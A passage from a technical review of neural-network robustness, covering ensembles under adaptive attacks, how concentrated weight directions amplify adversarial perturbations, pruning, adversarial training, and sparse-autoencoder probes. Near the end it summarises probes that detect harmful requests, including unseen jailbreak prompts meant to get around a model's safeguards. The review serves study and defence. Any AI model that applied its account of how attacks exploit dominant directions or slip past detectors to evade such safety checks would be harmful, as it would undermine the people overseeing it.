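Selection alone hardly helped, because neither ordinary network had learned to rely on the bird. The comparison may be unfair to the gradient penalty, which worked best with dozens of models. DivDis also reached 90.4% on tumour images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the next best method. On CelebA, however, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while another method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned both using group labels.

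DivDis trains several heads to use different features, then keeps the one that works best. So its gains support choosing the right features rather than spreading reliance across many. Averaging the heads would let the misleading background affect the decision again.

### Ensembles under attack

For linear models, the dual-norm formula implies that averaging can help against sparse attacks but may not help against a small shift in every feature. If two models each put a weight of 1 on a different feature, averaging them halves the largest weight, but the weights still add up to 1. Deep networks are not linear, so this result is only a rough guide for them.

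Researchers have repeatedly proposed ensembles as defences and later found them weaker than they first seemed. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) found that ensembles that apply different transformations to the input were less robust than expected against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In security tasks, *CARE* (2024) found that an adaptive attack can easily defeat a simple ensemble defence. An ensemble that also trained on attacks did better, but the improvement may come more from the training than from the averaging.

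One recent defence, "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", seemed more convincing because it did well against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and the changes needed to fool it looked meaningful to people, which is typical of robust models. But *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used a stronger adaptive attack and found that the defence was much less robust than its first evaluation had suggested. Gradient masking had distorted that evaluation. Attacks usually follow the model's gradients to find a harmful change, and masking makes the gradients uninformative, so an attack can fail even though harmful changes exist. Much the same happened with an earlier defence, ME-Net, so in both cases changes that people could interpret were poor evidence of robustness.

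### What an auditor has to explain

Averaging linear models adds little work for an auditor, because the result is still one linear model, as with the bagged malware detector. Its list of features may be longer, since it includes every feature that any member uses. Averaging the weights of two networks also leaves a single network of the original size, though it may combine features from both.

An ensemble that averages the outputs of deep networks takes more work to audit, because all the networks remain in use. An auditor of the largest MultiColorMNIST ensemble would have to study 16 networks. For a single decision, the auditor can often average the members' attributions into one list, but explaining the members separately can be misleading. In the dog example, separate explanations would show that one model relied on grass and chose "cow", and another relied on brown fur and chose "camel".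 The auditor has to add up the models' scores to find out why the ensemble's answer is "dog".

An auditor trying to detect unfamiliar inputs may learn little more from disagreement between an ensemble's members than from a single network's own uncertainty. Abe and colleagues found that members disagree more on shifted data. But among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the amount of disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images.

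Training several models can make an audit easier if the designer keeps only one of them. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on images that paired a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, where both parts predicted the label. On one training image, heat maps highlighted the digit for one head and the photograph for the other. Someone who knew that only the photograph mattered could choose the right head from that image alone, and would then have only one model to explain.

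## Does concentration inside a neural network make it brittle?

A single network can also rely on few or many internal features, which are neurons and directions instead of pixels or words. An attacker can reach these only through the input. Networks trained at large learning rates depended on fewer neurons and were also less prone to shortcuts. But Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks were easier to fool with deliberate attacks when a few neurons or directions held most of their weight.

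### How a layer amplifies a small change

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of weights, the matrix W, in which each row holds one neuron's incoming weights. If a few rows hold most of the weight, the layer has neuron-level compressibility, meaning a designer can delete the other neurons with little effect.

The same matrix, like any other, has a set of perpendicular input directions and stretches each one by its own factor, called a singular value. The layer is spectrally compressible if a few singular values are much larger than the rest, so that a designer can drop the rest.

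The largest factor by which a layer can stretch any input is its operator norm. For Euclidean length, this is the largest singular value. The total weight of a layer is its Frobenius norm, ‖W‖F, which is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. It also equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, so two layers can have the same total weight and very different operator norms:

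| | Even layer | Concentrated layer |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 100 of size 1 | 4 of size 5, 96 of size 0 |
| Total weight | 10 | 10 |
| Typical stretch of a random change | 1 | 1 |
| Largest stretch | 1 | 5 |

Random noise grows equally in both layers, so testing with it would not reveal any difference. But an attacker who pushes the input along one of the four dominant directions gets five times the effect from a change of the same size.

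This helps the attacker only if the layer stretches the perturbation more than it stretches the image. If the image lay entirely along the dominant directions, both would grow by the same factor. Barsbey and colleagues therefore measured the change in a layer's output relative to its output for the clean image. In a network with one hidden layer, this ratio rose as the network became more compressible.

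### A bound on the damage

For spectral compressibility, Barsbey and colleagues prove that

largest stretch ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × (√h / k) × ‖W‖F

Here h is the number of singular values, and k is the number we treat as dominant. The share of their sum outside the top k is ε, so a more compressible layer has a smaller ε and a higher bound. A smaller k also raises the bound if ε stays the same. The spread β measures how far the k-th singular value falls below the largest. With k = 2, the singular values 10, 2, 1 and 1 have a spread of 0.8, while 6, 6, 1 and 1 have a spread of 0. Both sets have the same ε, but the first has one direction that an attacker can exploit far more than the others. The last term, ‖W‖F, separates the layer's overall scale from its structure.

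With k = 4, the bound for the even layer in the table is 0.04 × 10/4 × 10 = 1, which equals the true value. For the concentrated layer, the bound is 25, but the true value is 5. The proof replaces the sum of the singular values with √h‖W‖F, and the two are equal only when all singular values are the same. The bound is therefore loosest for the compressible layers it is meant to describe.

An upper limit that rises doesn't prove that the true value rises. For that we need a lower limit, which Barsbey and colleagues also derive:

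largest stretch ≥ √((1 − hε²)/k) × ‖W‖F

For the concentrated layer, this gives 10/√4 = 5, so a layer that puts all its weight into four directions must stretch at least one of them by a factor of at least five. The lower limit is informative only for strongly compressible layers, where ε is below 1/√h (0.1 for a layer with 100 singular values).

Multiplying the largest stretches of all the layers gives a limit for the whole network, but usually a very pessimistic one. The output that the first layer stretches most would have to point along the direction that the second layer stretches most, and so on. If the two directions are at right angles, the second layer may almost erase the perturbation. Barsbey and colleagues therefore multiply by an alignment factor for each pair of neighbouring layers, which is 1 in the worst case and smaller otherwise. For a classifier with two classes, they conclude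 that

loss under attack ≤ ordinary loss + budget × limit for the network × size of the final weights

The experiments tested this bound on networks with two hidden layers that distinguished the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They varied the number of directions available to each layer and measured how much an attack raised the loss. The bound and the measured increase had a correlation of 0.947, but the bound was about ten times too large. The networks were also small and all of one type. The bound seems useful for ranking similar networks by vulnerability, but too loose to certify that any of them is safe.

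### Compressing networks on purpose

The cleanest experiments hold the total weight fixed, because a penalty that concentrates weight could also shrink it, and the two effects might cancel. Barsbey and colleagues trained a one-hidden-layer network on handwritten digits, penalizing the sum of the layer's singular values and resetting its Frobenius norm at every training step. A stronger penalty made the network easier to compress and much less accurate under attack.

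They also checked which directions the attacks used. For an ordinary network trained on small photographs, the perturbations of 100 images were spread over all 20 leading directions, while for a compressible one they were concentrated on a few. An attack with access to the weights converged on a dominant direction within six steps. One that could only query the network's scores took about 200 steps to do the same, so hiding the weights only slows the attack.

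Accuracy under attack also fell as compressibility rose in deeper fully connected networks, three types of convolutional network and transformers. The table shows results for two pretrained transformers, ViT and Swin, that the researchers fine-tuned with a penalty that concentrates weight in fewer neurons. They used ℓ∞ attacks at a quarter of the usual budget because stronger attacks can push accuracy so close to zero that differences disappear.

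| Strength of penalty | ViT, no attack | ViT, attack | Swin, no attack | Swin, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Compressing the Swin network lowered its ordinary accuracy by only 1.4 points but its accuracy under attack by 30 points. A designer who checked only ordinary accuracy would conclude that the compression had done almost no harm.

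The weakness also carries over to new tasks. The researchers used the penalty to train a network on one set of photographs, froze it, and trained a new final layer for a different set. The more compressible the original network was, the less robust the new classifier was. Training on attacked images raised robustness overall, but compressible networks still did worse than others trained the same way.

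A dominant direction is the same for every image, so it should allow a universal adversarial example, a single perturbation that fools the network on many images. To test this, Barsbey and colleagues compared two ways of making networks more sensitive. Scaling up all the weights made networks more vulnerable only to perturbations designed for individual images, while concentrating the weights also made them more vulnerable to universal ones. Training networks against universal perturbations sharply reduced the spread β among the dominant neurons. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because universal perturbations work only if the network has directions shared across images.

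In some convolutional networks, though, a weak penalty slightly raised robustness before stronger ones lowered it. An ordinary penalty on whole neurons also shrinks the weights, which helps at first. Raising the learning rate similarly improved a small network's resistance to ℓ∞ attacks until neuron-level compressibility began to rise.

Designers who need a small network may still have to accept some of this weakness. Barsbey and colleagues trained an ordinary network and a compressible one on attacked images, then removed growing shares of their filters, a convolutional network's equivalent of neurons. The compressible network was never as accurate or robust as the ordinary one was before pruning. But under heavy pruning the ordinary network's performance collapsed, while the compressible one kept much more of its performance. Results improved when they removed the same share of total weight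 from each layer, instead of the same number of filters. Discouraging large differences among the dominant filters also helped, because it lowers β without making the network harder to compress.

### Why moderate pruning can help

Earlier experiments seem to contradict these results. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted a network's smallest individual weights and retrained the rest. This is unstructured pruning, because the deleted weights can be anywhere in the network, whereas structured pruning removes whole neurons or directions. Up to a certain level of pruning, the pruned networks resisted both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks better than the originals.

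Linear classifiers behaved differently. Pruning made them more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but not to ℓ2 attacks, as the dual norms would suggest.

Guo and colleagues also encouraged sparse activity, by penalising networks for having many active neurons. The table gives the share of neurons feeding the last layer that were silent, the accuracy under a dense ℓ∞ attack, and the average Euclidean change needed to fool the network:

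| Network | Silent neurons | Accuracy under attack | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 45% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| Fully connected | 76% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| Fully connected | 95% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| Convolutional | 51% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| Convolutional | 97.5% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| Convolutional | 99.6% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

In both networks, robustness rises and then falls as sparsity increases, while ordinary accuracy changes by less than half a point. The best level of sparsity differs a lot between them, so a designer can't copy a percentage from one network to another. The ℓ∞ attacks in this study were quick, and a longer search for harmful changes might show a smaller benefit.

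Guo and colleagues explain the benefit with a bound on how fast the network's scores can change with its input. Deleting weights at random lowers this bound on average. But deleting weights without enlarging the others also reduces the total weight, which Barsbey and colleagues held fixed in their most controlled experiments. Lowering the bound also isn't enough by itself to make the network more robust. Halving all the weights in the last layer would halve the network's sensitivity, but it would also halve the winning class's lead, so an attacker would need exactly the same perturbation as before.

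The position of the remaining weights also matters. For an ℓ∞ attack, a neuron's sensitivity is the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. Suppose a neuron has 100 weights whose squares add up to 1. If they are equal, each is 0.1 and their sum is 10. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the sum is 1. Sparsity within a neuron therefore reduces the damage from an ℓ∞ attack, while concentrating a layer's weight in a few neurons increases it.

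The neuron-level version of Barsbey and colleagues' bound includes both effects, and they tested the two together. An ℓ1 penalty on individual weights could compensate for the harm from concentrating weight in a few neurons, but it did not protect networks with a few dominant singular values against ℓ2 attacks. Sparsity helps only when its kind matches the kind of attack.

Very heavy unstructured pruning can cause the structural problem that lighter pruning avoids. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies this through the condition number, which is a layer's largest singular value divided by its smallest. Suppose a layer scales one direction by 5 and another by 0.1, giving it a condition number of 50. An image of length 1 along the weak direction and a perturbation of length 0.02 along the strong direction both come out with length 0.1, so a perturbation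 2% the size of the image becomes as large as the image after one layer. If pruning empties a row or column, the smallest singular value may fall to zero, making the condition number infinite.

Feng and colleagues added a penalty meant to keep the condition number low while they trained pruned networks on attacked images. For a large network, accuracy under a strong set of attacks rose from 49.9% to 54.1% with 90% of the weights removed, and from 45.6% to 53.5% with 95% removed. The penalty helped more at the higher sparsity, as their theory predicts. However, it acts on the overall size of the weights, which limits the largest singular value but does not raise the smallest, so the improvement may come more from smaller weights than from a better condition number.

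They also report that accuracy under attack rose from 69% to 73% as their method went from no pruning to 90% pruning, while two rival methods lost accuracy. Both figures are far above the 57.6% that their main results give for the same type of network, attack and level of pruning. The direction of the effect matches Guo and colleagues' findings, but its size is uncertain.

Pruning can also help a network trained on attacked images by leaving it fewer parameters to overfit with. Large networks often become more robust on their training images than on new ones. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) found that an appropriate amount of sparsity during training substantially narrows this gap. A network that benefits in this way could still have a few dangerous directions.

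### What adversarial training does to reliance

Several of these results involve adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst allowed version of each input. The search for that version usually takes several small steps along the gradient, pulling the image back whenever the total change exceeds the attack's limit. The designer's choice of attack affects which features the model relies on.

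Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, work this out for a linear model that predicts a number from normally distributed features. Let σ² be the model's ordinary squared error and b the attacker's budget. If the attacker changes the features by at most b in the ℓp norm, the average loss under attack is

σ² + 2cbσ‖w‖q + b²‖w‖q²

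where ‖w‖q is the dual norm of the attack and c = √(2/π), about 0.8. Adversarial training therefore works like a penalty on the weights that grows with the budget.

For an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty uses ‖w‖1, as the lasso does, so we would expect the model to rely on fewer features. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues proved in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2020) that ℓ∞ adversarial training gives sparse attributions in single-layer networks. They found that it also makes attributions much more concentrated in deep image classifiers, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. An ℓ1 penalty during ordinary training did not concentrate them as much. In this case, a designer can get both robustness and shorter explanations from the same training.

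But the remaining features may be the wrong ones. Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core feature in the training data. The table shows how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the score:

| Weight on core and spurious feature | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

If a model uses the spurious feature alongside the core one, an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker has to divide the budget between them, so adversarial training against these attacks encourages using both. An ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature by the full budget, so the spurious one brings no advantage unless it varies over a wider range than the core one. If it is always three times the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on it alone gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the ℓ∞ attacker can move the score only a third as far.

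Moayeri and colleagues found the same conditions in simulations where the features were correlated but not identical. Larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets made the model rely more on spurious features, while ℓ∞ training did so only when those features had a larger scale. Under a very strong ℓ1 attack, the weights became equal, so with four core and six spurious features, 60% of the squared weight would be on the spurious ones. When the researchers broke the spurious correlations, a model that used all the features was always more vulnerable to the change than one that used only the core features.

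They looked for this effect in 20 image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, ten with ℓ2 attacks and ten with ℓ∞ attacks. In one test, they replaced each image's background with one from the same class of object or from a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two measures how much a network depends on backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks depended on them more than an ordinary network did, compared with only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. In the most strongly trained ℓ2 ResNet50, random backgrounds removed 18.9% of the accuracy, compared with 9.7% in the ordinary version. On Waterbirds, misleading backgrounds lowered accuracy more than in an ordinary network for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks.

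Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, which could by itself explain poor results on unfamiliar images. The adversarially trained ResNet50 got 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet images right, compared with 75.8% without adversarial training. Moayeri and colleagues therefore compared how much of their ordinary accuracy the networks kept on unfamiliar images. All networks kept about the same share when blur or noise degraded both objects and backgrounds. The adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share on photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions. This is consistent with those networks relying more on context, but the photographs also show objects from unusual angles, which could cause difficulty regardless of context.

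The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs and that training data are unlimited. It also doesn't explain why ℓ∞ training reduced reliance on backgrounds in some wider networks. But its main prediction, that ℓ2 training increases this reliance more than ℓ∞ training does, held in most tests.

Moayeri and colleagues also produced the effect in reverse. They tinted training photographs slightly red or green, depending on the class, and kept the same relationship between colour and class in the test images. The stronger the relationship, the better the networks withstood attacks, and it helped up to four times as much under attack as it did without one. As long as a spurious feature stays linked to the label, an attacker has one more feature to overcome.

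### Neurons that respond to one class

A network can also concentrate its computation in a few neurons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off neurons one after another and measured how much accuracy fell. Networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels lost accuracy sooner than networks that had learned real patterns. Even among networks trained on correct labels, those that depended less on individual neurons tended to do better on new images.

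They also measured class selectivity, which compares a neuron's average response to its favourite class, m₁, with its average response to all the others, m₂:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Such neurons are easy to label, so an auditor might look at them first. But a neuron's selectivity poorly predicted how much accuracy the network lost without it, so the neurons that are easiest to label may not be the ones that matter most for accuracy.

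This was a correlation, but Leavitt and Morcos (2020) then changed selectivity directly in *Selectivity considered harmful* by adding a term to the training objective that raised or lowered it. Networks could often lose much of their selectivity without losing accuracy, and some became more accurate, while raising selectivity reduced accuracy. In a second paper from the same year, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, they found that less selective networks were more robust to natural corruptions such as blur and noise, but more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks.

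Selectivity and compressibility can vary independently, because a network can have thousands of highly selective neurons and still spread its weight evenly over them. The result for attacks therefore need not contradict what Barsbey and colleagues found, though it appears to be the opposite. A designer asking whether concentration is dangerous has to specify whether it means few neurons per decision, few classes per neuron or few dominant directions per layer.

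### Outlier features in CLIP

The strongest example of internal concentration occurring alongside robustness is CLIP, the image model that Wortsman and colleagues averaged with its fine-tuned version. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) compared 39 models to learn what distinguishes those that stay accurate on five natural variants of ImageNet. They examined the last layer of each image encoder, which represents a picture as a list of at least several hundred numbers.

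In many of the robust models, a few of these numbers were far larger than the rest. The researchers call them outlier features and measure them with kurtosis, which takes each number's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raises it to the fourth power, and averages the results. Numbers drawn from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of about 3. If one of 100 numbers is 10 and the rest are 0, the kurtosis is about 98.

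Kurtosis was well above 3 in many of the CLIP models trained on large, varied collections of web images. It was about 3 in networks trained only on ImageNet and in CLIP models trained on a captioned version of ImageNet, none of which were robust. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet lowered both its robustness and its kurtosis. When Crabbé and colleagues moved gradually from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, the two measures changed closely together.

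Outlier features may not be what causes robustness. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that both come from large and diverse training data, so creating outliers in a network trained on ImageNet might not make it more robust. Some robust models lacked outlier features, so their absence is not a sign of fragility. They could still be a useful warning sign, since a designer can compute kurtosis without data from the new setting. However, the comparison covers only shifts around ImageNet, and the researchers mention other work in which CLIP's advantage disappeared when a different dataset was the starting point.

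Crabbé and colleagues also counted how many human concepts each model encoded. They used images labelled with 1,197 concepts, such as colours, materials and types of scene, and treated a concept as encoded if a single direction in the last layer could reliably separate images with it from images without it. The robust CLIP models encoded more concepts than networks trained to classify ImageNet. But some CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet images encoded about as many and were not robust, so encoding more concepts did not guarantee robustness to a shift in the data. The number of concepts seemed to depend more on the text used in training.

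The dominant directions were not easy to interpret either. In two of the CLIP transformers, the most important direction responded most clearly to "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated" textures. In most of the CLIP models, a direction encoded more than ten concepts on average, so an auditor who found the few strongest directions would still have to work out which concept mattered for a given picture.

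CLIP can be robust to natural variants of ImageNet and still become fragile to attacks. The two kinds of concentration also differ, since outlier features are concentrated activity and compressibility is concentrated weight. When Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on captioned photographs with a penalty that concentrated its weights in fewer neurons, its accuracy on attacked ImageNet images fell as the penalty grew, even though the fine-tuning had not used ImageNet.

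## Are classifiers built on a few interpretable internal features more robust?

A typical direction inside CLIP is hard to interpret because it encodes several concepts at once. Researchers have built tools that try to separate these mixtures into features that each represent one concept. If the tools work, a designer can build a classifier on a handful of these features, and an auditor can read the whole rule. In most tests so far, classifiers that use the full representation have done as well or better on unfamiliar data. Several teams had expected the classifiers with few features to do better, because a rule based on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to depend on accidental patterns.

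### How a network stores more features than it has neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each feature has its own direction in the network's internal state, but there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles. They overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, an effect called interference.

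For example, two neurons can store three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of its state and that feature's direction. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so if only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks set negative values to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But if the first two features are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their true strength. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

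It also makes individual neurons hard to label, since each one helps to store several features. A neuron or direction is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find monosemantic directions by rewriting the network's state f as a few active latents:

latents z = topK(W_enc (f − b) + c)

reconstruction = W_dec z + b

The first step computes a value for every latent, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. The second adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its value. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b and c to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original state. The directions in W_dec are the SAE's dictionary. Training doesn't specify which concepts the latents should represent, so researchers label them afterwards, often by asking a language model to describe the texts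 that activate each one.

### Sparse codes and sparse probes

The SAE's output is a sparse code, because few latents are active at once. A classifier that reads this code may still rely on a great many latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used an SAE with about 131,000 latents, of which 114 are active on average. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal state:

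| Probe | Features it can use in total | Features active for a typical input |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on the raw state | Every number in the state | Nearly all |
| Probe on the whole sparse code | About 131,000 latents | About 114 |
| Sparse probe on 16 chosen latents | 16 latents | At most 16 |

Only the sparse probe gives an auditor a short list of latents that covers every decision. With a probe on the whole code, one decision may have a fairly short explanation, but the next can involve different latents.

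### Learning from wrong labels

The strongest evidence in favour of interpretable features comes from probes on whole codes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, challenged the common belief that monosemantic features reduce accuracy. They trained an image network without labels on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, then froze it and trained a linear classifier on its features. They compared ordinary features with two kinds of monosemantic ones. The first were an SAE's latents. The second came from a network whose outputs couldn't be negative during training, which makes them sparse and mostly specific to one class. The researchers also replaced a growing share of the classifier's training labels with wrong ones:

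| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | SAE latents | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 48.9% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

With clean labels the three were about equally accurate, but at 90% label noise the monosemantic features were ahead by 11.5 and 13.7 points. On CIFAR-100, a set of smaller photographs, the gains at 90% noise were 3.4 and 9.2 points.

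Learning from such bad labels is possible because the errors are spread over 99 wrong classes. Each wrong label appears on about 0.9% of a class's images and the right one on 10%, so the right label is 11 times as common as any other. A classifier can learn the right label from patterns shared by many images, but it learns the errors if it fits each image separately. Zhang and colleagues argue that monosemantic features are better separated and therefore make it harder to fit noise. Another of their experiments supports this. When they fine-tuned the whole network on a tenth of the labelled images, keeping the features monosemantic lowered accuracy on the training images but raised it by 3.9 points on new ones.

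They also trained classifiers on clean images and tested them on noisy ones. Both kinds of monosemantic features did better than ordinary features, and the advantage grew with the noise. This is closer to the robustness that matters after deployment, although random noise isn't chosen to exploit a model's weak points, as an attack would be.

All these classifiers could use every feature in the code, so the study shows a benefit of sparse codes but does not test reliance on a few features. Zhang and colleagues found that the more robust classifiers tended to depend on features that were more monosemantic, but this finding concerns the kind of feature, not how many the classifiers used.

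### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse probes, expecting interpretable latents to help most when a dense probe has trouble learning the right rule, for instance because data are scarce. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from the front page, and trained probes on the internal state of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers, then fitted a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that use the raw state, including logistic regression with an ℓ2 penalty.

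A designer would normally try several methods and keep the one that does best on validation data, so the researchers tested whether adding sparse probes to the available methods improves the final choice. With plenty of balanced data, sparse probes did best on validation data on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score. They also didn't help on average when data was scarce or class sizes were very unequal.

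In contrast to the image study, Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful advantage under label noise for a probe with 128 latents over dense logistic regression. They flipped up to half of the training labels. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this result, including the type of data and how much of the code the classifier could use. Label noise is also harder to overcome with only two classes. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves the correct label only 1.5 times as common as the wrong one, a much weaker signal than in Zhang and colleagues' data at 90% noise.

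One dataset did show a benefit from using very few features. It contains sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a classifier that used a single latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe with 128 latents, which agreed more often than dense logistic regression. All three had learned from the flawed labels. But they were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the single latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones.

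In the test most relevant to distribution shift, dense logistic regression generally did better than the sparse probe on changed data from eight datasets. Three had text translated into another language, two had unusually difficult examples of grammar and logic tasks, and three had names altered or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters.

The researchers looked for the cause in a task that asks whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". One latent, labeled "mentions of living rooms", ranked the English test sentences almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. On French sentences it scored 0.64. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active in English and not active at all in French. An auditor who read the label would probably expect the latent to work in French too. A short list of features with readable names can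 therefore mislead an auditor about how the classifier will behave under shift, even when the names describe the training data well.

Most of the loss on shifted data came from relevant latents that stopped working, rather than from spurious ones. The researchers took eight latents for each of three tasks and asked a language model to rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

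An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found that SAE probes had a slight advantage on bioweapons-related text. That study combined latents from the whole prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues' main tests used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also combined latents from the whole prompt, the share of tasks on which SAE probes performed best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the dense probes could also learn which tokens to use.

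### Harmful requests in unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task that matters more in practice, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They expected a sparse probe to pick up the few relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, while a dense one might also learn subtle patterns that happen to hold only in the training data.

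The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks (instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards), and the jailbreaks in the test had not appeared in training. Other prompts contained the text of a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters, so the probes had to detect what the user wanted rather than just alarming words.

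Dense probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Single latents from the original SAEs couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

In the more detailed results, sparse probes with five or more latents came close to the dense ones, though a small gap usually remained. The dense probe was so accurate that a sparse probe could at best have tied with it. The result is good evidence that dense probes can generalise well, but a task on which they fail would be a better test of whether sparse probes can outperform them.

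Part of the gap also came from the SAE itself. Dense probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the internal state did worse on unfamiliar prompts than dense probes trained on the original state. The SAE had discarded useful information, so a probe that reads a few latents is limited by that missing information as well as by the small number of features. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from using few features.

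Interpretable latents did help expose flaws in the training data. An early version of the sparse probe relied on a latent that responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final tests. The dense probes might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts, so the SAE may have contributed to their good results. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also find it by checking which words in ordinary text most strongly activated a dense probe, so an SAE is convenient but not always necessary for finding such flaws.

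### What the experiment tests

Sam Marks, who had used SAE latents to remove bias from classifiers, objected that these experiments reveal little about SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. Marks argued that the experiments instead test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that there was never a strong reason to expect this. If Marks is right, the negative results are stronger evidence against few-feature classifiers than against SAEs.

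Marks was answering a researcher who co-wrote the DeepMind post and had argued that a complete and clear decomposition should have worked better. The researcher replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that the gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The DeepMind team had also lost confidence in SAEs for other reasons, including failures on other tasks, and made fundamental research on them a lower priority. The team later became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data.

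Marks suggested that a fairer test would let a person read the latents' labels and decide which ones the classifier may use. Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies, removing latents related to gender without needing data that separated gender from profession. Simply deleting gendered words later proved to work well too, and Marks accepts that this makes the success less impressive. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the same idea on a small scale by having a language model judge which latents were irrelevant and removing those, which helped only slightly.

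### Questions without an answer

Dense probes don't always generalise well either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's internal state shows that a question has no answer in the text provided. They trained probes on 2,000 questions about short passages and tested them on other kinds of problems. In one set, the model had to work out an expression such as n × t without a value for t. In another, it had to give the age of either a famous actor or an unknown person.

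On familiar questions, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and the dense probe about 90%. Results on new material varied. Both kinds of probe did well on the equations, and a few latents matched the dense probe on another set of questions about passages. Some latents did fairly well on the celebrity questions, where the dense probe did badly, but the latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions.

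Probes that used more latents were more accurate on familiar questions, but did no better than the best single latent on other questions. This is the most direct evidence on whether the number of latents matters, because all of these probes use the same SAE. It suggests that adding latents doesn't help when the designer chooses the wrong ones based on the training data.

At an earlier layer of the network, the researchers found better latents for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but these were not the ones chosen using the original training questions. A designer with labelled examples from the new setting could have found them. Without such examples, the designer faces the same difficulty as in choosing among input features before a shift, except that there are 131,000 candidates.

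### When familiar features appear in new combinations

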